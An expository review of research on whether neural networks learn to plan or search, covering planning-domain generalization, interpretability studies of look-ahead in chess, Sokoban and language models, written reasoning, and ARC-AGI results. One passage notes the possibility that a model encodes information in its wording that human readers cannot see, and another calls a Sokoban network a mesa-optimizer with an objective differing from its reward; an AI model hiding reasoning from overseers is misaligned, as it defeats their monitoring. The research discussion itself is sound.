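Classical planning, a branch of AI, provides test problems with explicit rules. A planning domain defines the possible relations between objects and the actions that change them. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Each Blocksworld instance specifies a set of blocks, a starting arrangement and a goal. General planners take the domain and instance as input and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

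Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained a network for each of ten domains on small instances and tested it on much larger ones. In Blocksworld, the training instances had at most 29 blocks and the test instances had up to 488. During training, the network guided a search similar to A* and learned from what the search found. Afterwards, it could either act alone, taking the highest-scoring action at each step, or guide the same kind of search.

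The network is the same in both cases, so this is a good test of what search adds. The search stopped after an hour or 10,000 expansions, each of which tries one action in one state. For comparison, the table includes LAMA, a general planner that searches and needs no training.

| Domain | Network alone | Network with search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% |
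| Miconic | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Ferry | 87% | 77% | 78% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 100% |
| Childsnack | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Rovers | 24% | 11% | 79% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |
| Average | 62% | 47% | 63% |

On average, the networks alone did about as well as LAMA, and adding search made them worse in eight of the ten domains. Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons why search hurt. Large instances have too many possible actions to search within the limits, and the hardest Childsnack instance has 46.7 million possible first actions. The networks were also better at ranking the actions available in one state than at comparing states. A network acting alone only has to rank actions, but search has to decide which of many states to explore next.

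Search helped in Sokoban and Floortile but not in Rovers or Satellite. In Sokoban, a policy that commits to each action cannot undo a bad push. The poor results in Rovers and Satellite probably have a different cause. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute them to distinctions that this type of network cannot represent.

Search has a clearer advantage on smaller puzzles because it can explore a larger share of the options. Aichmüller and colleagues also allowed up to 100,000 expansions or five hours for these. The network alone solved 681 of 1,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes, but with search it solved all of them, after an average of 207 expansions.

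In PushWorld, a related puzzle, the network trained on levels generated by a program, then attempted levels designed by people, which had larger and more varied shapes.

| PushWorld levels | Network alone | Network with search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 93 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Designed by people | 5 of 63 | 48 of 63 | 60 of 63 |

On the human-designed levels, the network was nearly useless as a policy but still guided search well. LAMA solved more of these levels than the guided search did, but needed roughly 30 times as many expansions on the levels that both solved. This is some of the best evidence that search helps with new combinations, because the network and the rules were the same with and without search.

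### Domains absent from training

The networks in those experiments cannot run in another domain, because each has separate parts for its own domain's relations. In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) built a policy network that takes the domain's description as part of its input, so it has the new domain's rules, unlike the chess network in Horde. It ignores the names of actions and represents each action by what that action requires and changes. For example, picking up and dropping a ball has the same structure as a passenger entering and leaving an elevator. Mangannavar and colleagues trained the network on seven domains and tested it on an eighth, where it chose one action at a time without searching over plans.

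They repeated this for all eight domains and compared the results with random legal actions. The table also shows GADAR's results on domains it was trained on, and the results of GABAR, an earlier system that trains a separate network for each domain. GABAR's test instances were not identical to GADAR's.

| Domain | Random actions | GADAR, unseen domain | GADAR, domain in training | GABAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
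| Visitall | 6.0% | 68.0% | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| Spanner | 13.8% | 29.2% | 47.9% | 92.0% |
| Blocksworld | 0.2% | 23.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Rovers | 5.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 82.0% |
| Miconic | 1.1% | 19.0% | 61.9% | 100% |
| Grid | 0% | 12.1% | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Gripper | 0% | 6.0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Logistics | 0% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 79.0% |
| Average | 3.3% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 92.5% |

GADAR did better than random actions in every unseen domain, so some of what it learned transferred. In Visitall, where an agent has to visit a set of places, its plans were on average within 3 percent of the length of those from a planner that searches, on the instances that both solved. In most other domains, it solved far fewer instances than when it had been trained on the domain.

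In Logistics, loading a truck and loading an airplane have the same structure apart from the type of vehicle, so a network that ignores names may fail because it cannot tell which action is useful. GADAR did no better when its training included Logistics, which suggests that the problem lies in how it represents actions. The failure on Gripper is harder to explain, because Gripper shares its main structure with Miconic, which was in the training set.

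GADAR also uses some search. Before the network runs, a short breadth-first search counts the steps between each type of action and the goal, and the network receives these counts as input. This search covers a handful of action types instead of possible plans, but it does part of what a planner does. When Mangannavar and colleagues removed the counts, along with links showing which actions make others possible, the average on unseen domains fell to 0.6 percent. The program that carries out the plan also chooses another action when it returns to a state it has already visited, which explains why even random actions sometimes succeed.

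A planner like LAMA learns nothing from earlier domains, so every domain is new to it. LAMA still solved an average of 63 percent of the large instances in Aichmüller and colleagues' ten domains. GADAR was tested on different instances, so the averages are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that search has an advantage when the domain is unfamiliar and its rules are available.

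Language models can fail in a similar way. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 1.7 billion weights on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains. Each problem included a description of its domain. The model wrote valid plans for 82.9 percent of new problems in those domains but for none of the 500 problems in two unseen domains. Further training that rewarded valid plans did not improve this. Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary symbols greatly reduced its success even in familiar domains, so it seems to have relied partly on the words themselves. Much larger models might do better.

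Part of the difficulty may be that knowledge of how actions work does not transfer from one domain to another. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) tested whether a learned model could identify the state that follows an action. For new problems in a familiar domain, the correct state was among the model's top five choices 54.6 percent of the time. In unseen domains, this fell to 6.6 percent, 2.7 percentage points above chance. A search that relied on these predictions would also fail in unseen domains.

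An imperfect learned guide can still help a search in a new domain if the search has the correct rules. *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (2023) trained networks to estimate the distance to the goal without tying them to particular domains. Searches that used these estimates did better than unguided searches in every domain except Sokoban. As with the straight-line distance in the maze, a search can recover from a wrong estimate, whereas a policy that acts on the estimate immediately cannot.

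Policies without a search procedure therefore handle new instances best, sometimes even when the instances are more than ten times larger than those in training. They are weaker where one mistake is fatal or a move's benefit appears only much later. On new combinations, they mostly follow the rules, but their choices can get much worse. They usually fail when the rules are new, even if their input describes them. This pattern fits step 2, because learned rules cover less as problems become less familiar. It only partly supports the claim that search is required, because a system facing new rules also needs an accurate world model, which search cannot supply.

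## Look-ahead found inside trained networks

A network that runs without an external tree search may still have learned to look ahead, which means using information about future moves or states to choose its current output. Researchers have looked for this in networks that play chess, solve Sokoban levels and write text. Finding it would count against the view that a network is only a collection of heuristics, but look-ahead in one game is not necessarily general-purpose search.

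### Reading activations and changing them

During a forward pass, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In *probing*, a researcher records the activations on thousands of inputs and trains a simple second model, the probe, to predict something from them, such as where a chess piece will land two turns later. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, and a similar probe fails on an untrained network, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

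However, the network may not use the information a probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the model doesn't need to plan anything.

To find out whether a network uses what it stores about a future move, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its present move changes. In *patching*, they replace some activations with those from a run on a different input. In *ablation*, they remove some activations, for instance by setting them to zero. If altering the stored information changes the present move, the move depends on that information. A large enough change can also break the network, so researchers compare the effect with that of similar changes elsewhere in the network.

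Probes that differ modestly in accuracy can differ widely in how often editing the activations they rely on changes a network's behavior as intended. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained several probes on one network. A probe for which box the player would push next scored 74 out of 100 for accuracy, but editing the activations it relied on changed the player's action as intended only 5.5 percent of the time. A probe for the direction in which boxes would move scored 86, and the edits worked 49 percent of the time.

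### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's neural network without the program's tree search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about each one. From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner's team kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, because simple patterns might be enough to solve the easier ones.

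In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its choice should depend on what it stores about h4.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the changed position and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original position. When they patched the third move's destination square in a middle layer, the odds of the correct first move fell, on average, by enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. For comparison, they patched squares that were neither the destination of the first or third move nor the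 site of the change. Even the most influential of these in each puzzle would have lowered the probability only to about 37 percent.

Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route that the information takes. A transformer's attention heads carry information from one position to another, here from square to square. One head often links the square of the third move to the square of the first. The researchers set this link to zero, one of about 1.5 million such links. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. Removing the head's other 4,095 links had a much smaller effect.

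Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square. The effect was at least as large in 60 percent of these puzzles, which suggests that the network computes what the piece could do after it arrives. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

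This is strong evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead. But Jenner and colleagues tested only 2.5 percent of the original puzzles, chosen because look-ahead seemed likely in them. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they say could be called search. Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. They could not establish why, but the reply may usually have been obvious. A full tree search would have to consider the opponent's other possible replies.

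Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether the network considers more than one line of play. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which two first moves were roughly equally good and the network gave them similar probabilities. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore seems to compare two continuations, which is closer to selection than anything in the earlier experiments.

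Cruz also tested for look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. The effects weakened with distance. A probe for the seventh move was not very accurate, but it still did better than a probe on an untrained network.

The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered most when the opponent captured a piece on the square where it had just landed, as in the knight sacrifice, and when checkmate was near. Another head was more active in positions without a checkmate. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head mattered much. Jenner and colleagues' filter had favored sacrifices. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83 percent of the puzzles that remained, compared with 47 percent before filtering, so their results partly describe how the network handles that situation in particular.

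The main head also responded to the same pattern of captures whether it occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This reuse makes the mechanism more general than a rule for one kind of sacrifice, but it is still a mechanism for chess tactics. Cruz says the experiments cannot determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns, and leaves tests on unfamiliar positions and changed rules to future work.

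Leela's network, like the chess networks described earlier, learned from the results of tree searches, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a network would learn to look ahead from rewards alone.

### A planner learned from rewards

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to play Sokoban using only rewards. The network gained points for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and lost a little for every step. It had no explicit world model and no examples of search to imitate. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs them three times before each action. It also keeps its activations from one action to the next, so it can continue a computation over many steps.

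After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues' network solved 99 percent of unseen levels of the basic type. A network with a built-in procedure for imagining future moves solved 84 percent. Their network's performance fell by only 3.5 percent when they tested it with seven boxes instead of the usual four. Making the player stand still for a few steps at the start gave the network more time to compute, and it solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty.

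Guez and colleagues defined planning by a network's behavior: a planner copes with varied situations, learns from little data and benefits from extra time. A very good set of heuristics could also meet this definition. Guez and colleagues recognized the problem when they asked whether the definition should include a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Later researchers therefore trained networks of the same design and looked inside them.

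Bush and colleagues used a probe to read from the network whether the player would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. The predicted routes became more accurate when the network got extra time before acting.

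The researchers then used levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route in up to 98.8 percent of trials when the routes were for the player, and up to 80.6 percent when they were for a box. Similar changes in random directions, made in the same layer, worked in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of trials, respectively. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once a probe could read its plans well.

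### What extra steps add

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network planned far ahead. A probe predicted over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Six idle steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, much as Guez and colleagues had found, but the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 idle steps.

The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. On levels that the network solved only with the idle steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it ran without them, which could block the rest of the solution.

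The network also gained extra computing time on its own. The player sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although each step lost points. The plans that the probe detected improved about 60 percent faster during these circles than at comparable times. When the researchers imposed six idle steps, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network had apparently learned to give up a few points so that it could compute for longer before an irreversible push.

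### How the Sokoban planner works

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the procedure in the weights themselves. The network has sets of activations laid out like the board, each of which stands for a direction of movement. A high value on a square in the "right" set means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

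1. It marks short pieces of route beside the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It lengthens each piece one square at a time, preferring to continue straight and turning when it can't.
3. If a piece runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last part, so that another branch can grow.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

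The network can therefore give up a dead end, like the corridor to P in the maze, before the player takes a step. To confirm that the negative signal was responsible, the researchers made it positive at the walls in one level. The network then planned a route through a wall.

The researchers erased what the network had stored from earlier steps. Its success rate fell by 57.6 percent when they did this in the sets of activations that hold the plan, compared with 10.5 percent in the other sets. More sets hold the plan than don't, but when the researchers used the same number from each group, erasure in the plan-holding sets still reduced the success rate by 41.3 percent.

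Whether this is search depends on the definition. In 2024, the group concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They found no record of a plan's value, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A* had to explore more. The 2025 analysis found competing routes and a way of choosing between them, so the network fits the narrow definition much better than the 2024 results suggested. But the routes are partial, and the choice depends on which signal is stronger at a square. The researchers did not identify any part of the network that compares the total rewards of finished plans.

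They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and describe the strength of a route as something like an internal measure of value. This measure differs from the reward. In one test, they started the network with two half-built routes that were equally close to completion, one 13 squares long and the other seven. It chose the longer route, even though every step loses points. The network normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, without recording their length. This is a harmless example of training producing an objective that differs from the reward. It is less clear that the network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires an objective represented inside the system, because the "objective" here is the way signals spread from targets and walls.

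The result shows that gradient descent can build a working planner, with backtracking, from rewards alone and in a network with only about 1.3 million weights. However, the network's design made this easier. It applies the same weights to every square and repeats its layers, so training had to learn the rule for extending a route only once for each of several layers, not once for each square and each step. Guez and colleagues found that a recurrent network without the board-like layout solved only 74 percent of levels and did not benefit from extra time. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a layered network without recurrence, and in a simplified version of Pac-Man.

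### How far the planner carries over

Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming plans in levels unlike those in training, including some with extra boxes and targets and some where walls appeared or vanished during play. These examples suggest that the network adjusts its plan to the current board, but they do not measure how often it succeeds.

In their 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues measured success on a separate collection of levels, many larger than the 10-by-10 boards used in training. The last part of the network accepts only boards of that size, so they replaced it with a small probe that turned the plan into actions.

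| Board size | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training size | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The network solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels, so the planner generalizes to some extent. It solved only a low share of levels at the familiar size, so board size was not the only difficulty. The replacement part probably caused some of the failures, since it matched the original network's action only 77.9 percent of the time on ordinary levels.

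In a simpler test, the researchers isolated the effect of distance by building zigzag levels, where the route is long but easy to see. The network solved levels up to 15 squares on a side and failed from 16 upwards, however much time it had. A hand-written search algorithm would have solved the larger levels by running for longer.

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the signal for a route, which weakens slightly each time the route is extended. The weakening never mattered on small boards. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 squares on a side. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of another level that it had failed at 30 by 30. A larger increase could make the signals chaotic and leave the plan stuck on a wrong route.

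This repair is among the best evidence that learned look-ahead is responsible for success on unfamiliar levels, because strengthening the planner led directly to solutions the network had not found before. But the larger boards had the same rules, goal and kinds of parts as the ones it had trained on. The network had learned a procedure that was general in form, but the board sizes it had practiced on limited its range.

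### Words chosen in advance

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, but it can represent a word well before writing it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. One first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". A pattern of activations that stood for "rabbit" was already present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

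The researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit" and inserted one for another word, such as "green". The model usually wrote a different line that led naturally to the new word. In a sample of 25 poems, it ended the line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. The planned word also affected the words before it. For instance, "rabbit" led the model to write "like a", which set up a comparison to a rabbit.

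Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define planning in language models. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits. Their definition requires both. For example, a model might represent "Austin" while it is still writing "the capital of Texas is", but it could write "is" without that representation, so this need not involve backward planning.

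They tested this on five models of the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. In the simplest task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model can choose correctly between "a" and "an" only if it has some information about the coming noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy when the answer was "an" rose with size, and the largest model got more than 80 percent of these cases right.

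Inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen found patterns that represented the planned word and fed into others that favored the right article. Removing the planned-word patterns made the models worse at producing "an". Making these patterns five times stronger corrected many mistakes, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which often failed without the change. Neither change had much effect on "a", which is far more common and which a model can produce by default. The models could rely on this heuristic in the usual case, and planning mattered when they needed "an" instead.

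The models also choose between "is" and "are" according to a number they have not yet written, as in "there is 1 dog left". Hanna and Ameisen use this result to answer a possible objection, that "an accountant" is so familiar that the model treats it as a single word. "There is 1 dog left" is less likely to be a stored phrase.

The evidence for longer plans was much weaker. The largest model completed about 60 percent of couplets with an exact rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the patterns for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so they do plan ahead to some extent. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach than the original words did. The model seemed to generate most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then retrieve the sound from the first line near the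 end.

In a small minority of couplets, larger models also had a few patterns for specific upcoming words, which sometimes shaped a short phrase such as "in the night". *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares implicit planning across language models, reports circuits similar to those in Haiku, so the ability is not unique to one company's model. How far ahead a model plans may depend on its size, its training or both.

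Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have "piecemeal" planning abilities rather than one circuit for every planning task. Whether a model plans depends on its capacity, the task's complexity, and how common and important the task is in training. They suggest that backward planning is especially hard to learn because the model needs a different way of working back from the goal in each context, so training makes simpler improvements first.

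That account resembles Vendrov's picture of training more than Wentworth's. A single retargetable procedure should become more worthwhile as the number of tasks grows, but here each kind of planning seems to develop separately. The comparison is limited because the models were fairly small and were trained mostly to predict human-written text, which supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have missed it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

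### What a general-purpose module would look like

The findings make it hard to argue that trained networks contain only rules that map the current situation directly to an action. The Sokoban network is the clearest counterexample, since it builds a plan, abandons the parts that fail and acts on the rest. A defender of heuristics can still describe each step of its planning as a small learned rule, such as "extend this route by one square". But when combined in a loop, these rules carry out the planning that the skeptic said heuristics would make unnecessary.

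General-purpose search would also need to serve many kinds of problem. Researchers could look for it by disabling the suspected planner in a network that handles several kinds of task. If one module did the planning for all of them, performance should fall on every task that needs planning and stay about the same on the rest. Existing results suggest that planning is not shared in this way. Different attention heads matter in different chess positions, and the Qwen models plan articles and rhymes in different ways. This evidence is not conclusive, because a shared module could be spread over many components, and Cruz notes that patching may miss effects of that kind.

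Researchers could also swap the planner's goal to test whether it can pursue different ones. In the couplet experiment, a small-scale version of this test, the model wrote a suitable line for whichever word the researchers inserted. The Sokoban planner can find routes to targets anywhere on the board. In both cases, the new goal was of a familiar type. A stronger test would use a new type of goal, such as lining boxes up along a wall, or a new rule, such as boxes that slide.

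Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The networks in these experiments either played a single game or planned only a few words ahead.

If look-ahead is what allows a network to solve new problems, as the argument for search holds, disabling it should hurt performance more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones of equal difficulty. The experiments did not test this directly. Jenner and colleagues chose their chess puzzles for difficulty, not novelty. In Sokoban, erasing the network's plans reduced its success on unseen levels, but the researchers did not compare this with the reduction on training levels. The test of the repaired planner on large boards comes closest, but those boards were both less familiar and harder than the originals.

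Chess960 would suit this test. Researchers could find positions from shuffled starts and from ordinary games that are equally hard for a network, block the same look-ahead heads in both, and compare how much performance drops. A larger drop in the shuffled games would support step 3 for new combinations. If the drops were equal, the network would seem to use look-ahead for difficult problems in general, new or not.

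## Search carried out in text, code and teams of agents

Step 5 places the search inside the network. The Sokoban network fits this step because it repairs its plan before the player moves. But a language model working on a hard problem runs thousands or millions of forward passes, and it can store text, programs and test results between passes. The model and this stored material can together carry out a search even if no single forward pass does.

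Search "inside" a network could mean search within one forward pass, or within everything the network computes while reading back its own writing. It could also include the programs the network writes and runs, or a team of agents, which are copies of a model that take actions and exchange messages. Millidge distinguished the first two in his post for Conjecture. He wrote that a mesa-optimizer could form within a forward pass, or across several passes if earlier ones leave information for later ones to use. He said that passing on such information is almost the whole point of a scratchpad, and he regarded step-by-step written reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization.

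Each route has something that plays the part of candidate, score and revision:

| Route | Candidate | Score | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A line of attack | The model's own check | The model drops the line and writes another |
| Repeated sampling | A complete answer | A vote, a scoring model or an exact checker | None, or more samples |
| Writing programs | A program | Whether its output matches known examples | The model edits the program |
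| Teams of agents | An approach or partial proof | Reviews by other agents, numerical tests, a proof checker | New instructions that pool what the agents found |

### Trying and checking in writing

In the puzzle Countdown, a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A model could write that 30 + 4 − 3 is 31, which is one short. It could then write that 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8, and that 30 − 25 + 3 does. The first attempt is a candidate, the comparison with 32 scores it, and rewriting 32 as 8 × 4 reduces the problem to a smaller one. No single forward pass has to hold all of this, because later passes receive the text that earlier ones produced.

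*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of writing helps. Two models with about 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60 percent and Llama at 30. Qwen began to improve around step 30 of 250, when it started to write longer answers with more checking and backtracking, while Llama rarely checked or backtracked.

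The researchers then trained fresh copies of Llama on sample solutions before the reinforcement learning began:

- Samples that included backtracking brought Llama up to Qwen's level or above it.
- Samples that reached wrong answers but showed the same habits worked just as well.
- Samples in which meaningless placeholders filled the same length left Llama at 30 to 35 percent.

So neither the extra length nor the correct answers explain the gain, which is good evidence that the trying and checking contributed to it, though this evidence comes from small models and a puzzle well suited to search. Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that already appear in successful attempts. Those habits may come from human writing, since Llama also caught up after further training on mathematical web pages selected to contain more of them. This fits Hubinger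 and colleagues' suggestion that a network could learn to optimize by modeling people.

### What the writing leaves out

Researchers usually measure these habits by having another language model read the text. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses a prompt to count how often a model realizes that a path won't work and explicitly goes back. The instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) more strictly assign each step to one category. Noticing a failure counts as verification, changing course counts as backtracking, and just moving to the next calculation counts as neither.

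Both methods depend on the model putting its decisions into words, but Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen did this less later in training. At first it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed one attempt after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. It must still have been telling failures from successes, because it stopped at the right answer. A count of written checks would therefore have fallen even though the model was still checking its attempts.

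The text can also leave out computation that affects the answer. Many of the correct multiplications that Dziri and colleagues examined had mistakes in the written steps, so those steps cannot fully explain the answers. Millidge raised the possibility that a model could encode information in its wording that later passes could use but a human reader wouldn't see. The absence of written backtracking is therefore weak evidence against search, though its presence is decent evidence of search across passes.

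### Chollet's version of the argument

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has long argued that new tasks require a new program. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, which reports on a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, presents his argument that a system needs both a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program when it meets a new task. Language models had plenty of these functions but long lacked the ability to recombine them in this way.

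Chollet's argument resembles steps 1 to 3, with "program" in place of "strategy". He also accepts much of the reply to step 2, because he grants that the pieces can be learned in advance. But he thinks training cannot supply the particular arrangement of pieces that a new task needs.

In 2019, Chollet built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, around this idea. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape and turn it on its side. A solver may know how to do each step without ever having needed to do both together. The tasks assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and geometry. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, says solving them requires combining these ideas "on the fly".

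The most literal way to follow the argument is to search over programs. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of methods for solving the tests, assumes that some program captures the rule of any given puzzle. A computer that tried enough programs would eventually find it, but very inefficiently, because 100 basic operations can be combined into 100 million programs of four operations and a trillion of six. The program that won the first public competition in 2020 worked roughly this way, with operations that people had written by hand, and solved about 20 percent of the private tasks.

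Chollet thought that o3 also searched over programs, but ones written in ordinary language. In his account, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, each chain of written reasoning is a program for solving the task, and the language model's training guides which ones o3 explores. Such a search would explain why a single task could use tens of millions of tokens. Chollet acknowledged that this was speculation.

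Others disputed that o3 uses search. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o3's predecessor, o1, as "just an LLM trained with RL". He said that o3 took the same reinforcement learning further. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI suggested that o1 and o3 could both be forward passes from one language model. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind praised reasoning that a model generates word by word "rather than relying on search".

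The two descriptions are more compatible than they sound. Zhou and McAleese deny that a separate program steers the model through a tree of options, as in chess programs. But a model can still propose an idea, reject it and try another within a single long text, as Gandhi and colleagues' models did with no search program around them. The remaining dispute is over where this loop of proposing and rejecting ideas runs, and on either account it runs across many forward passes.

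### Where the ARC tests stand

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that language models answering without reasoning at test time still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Reasoning models did well on it and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025 that takes people about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds.

The foundation doubts that these later scores measure adaptation to new tasks. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Most test tasks are then close to at least one training task. This would be amortized optimization in which the model learns written reasoning. As evidence, the foundation notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' own code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

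ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, is harder to prepare for in this way. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

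That gap closed within six months. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
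| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small solve most of the grid puzzles but almost none of the games. This gap is consistent with dense training explaining part of their success on the puzzles, but it could also arise because only the games require exploration.

The games come closer to testing models on new rules than almost any other test described so far, since both the mechanics and the goal are unfamiliar. Policies trained on planning domains mostly failed when faced with this much novelty, but the best language models of late 2026 no longer do, at least in small games with fixed rules and no randomness. Developers could in principle generate practice games too, which would make the test games less new.

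ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by the number of moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96 percent of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying moves at random in the game. But the score doesn't count reasoning, tool calls or anything else between moves, so the model could have considered any number of plans before each move.

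### Programs, weights and drafts

The record of the ARC tests includes several ways of fitting computation to a new task, and they differ in where the fitting happens.

In *test-time training*, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights using the task's own examples before the network answers. The base optimizer, which normally stops when training ends, runs again for each problem. The search candidates are weight settings, and the score is the error on the examples. This method reached 53.5 percent on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024. In 2025, a team from NVIDIA combined it with generated practice tasks and won that year's competition with 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with 4 billion weights.

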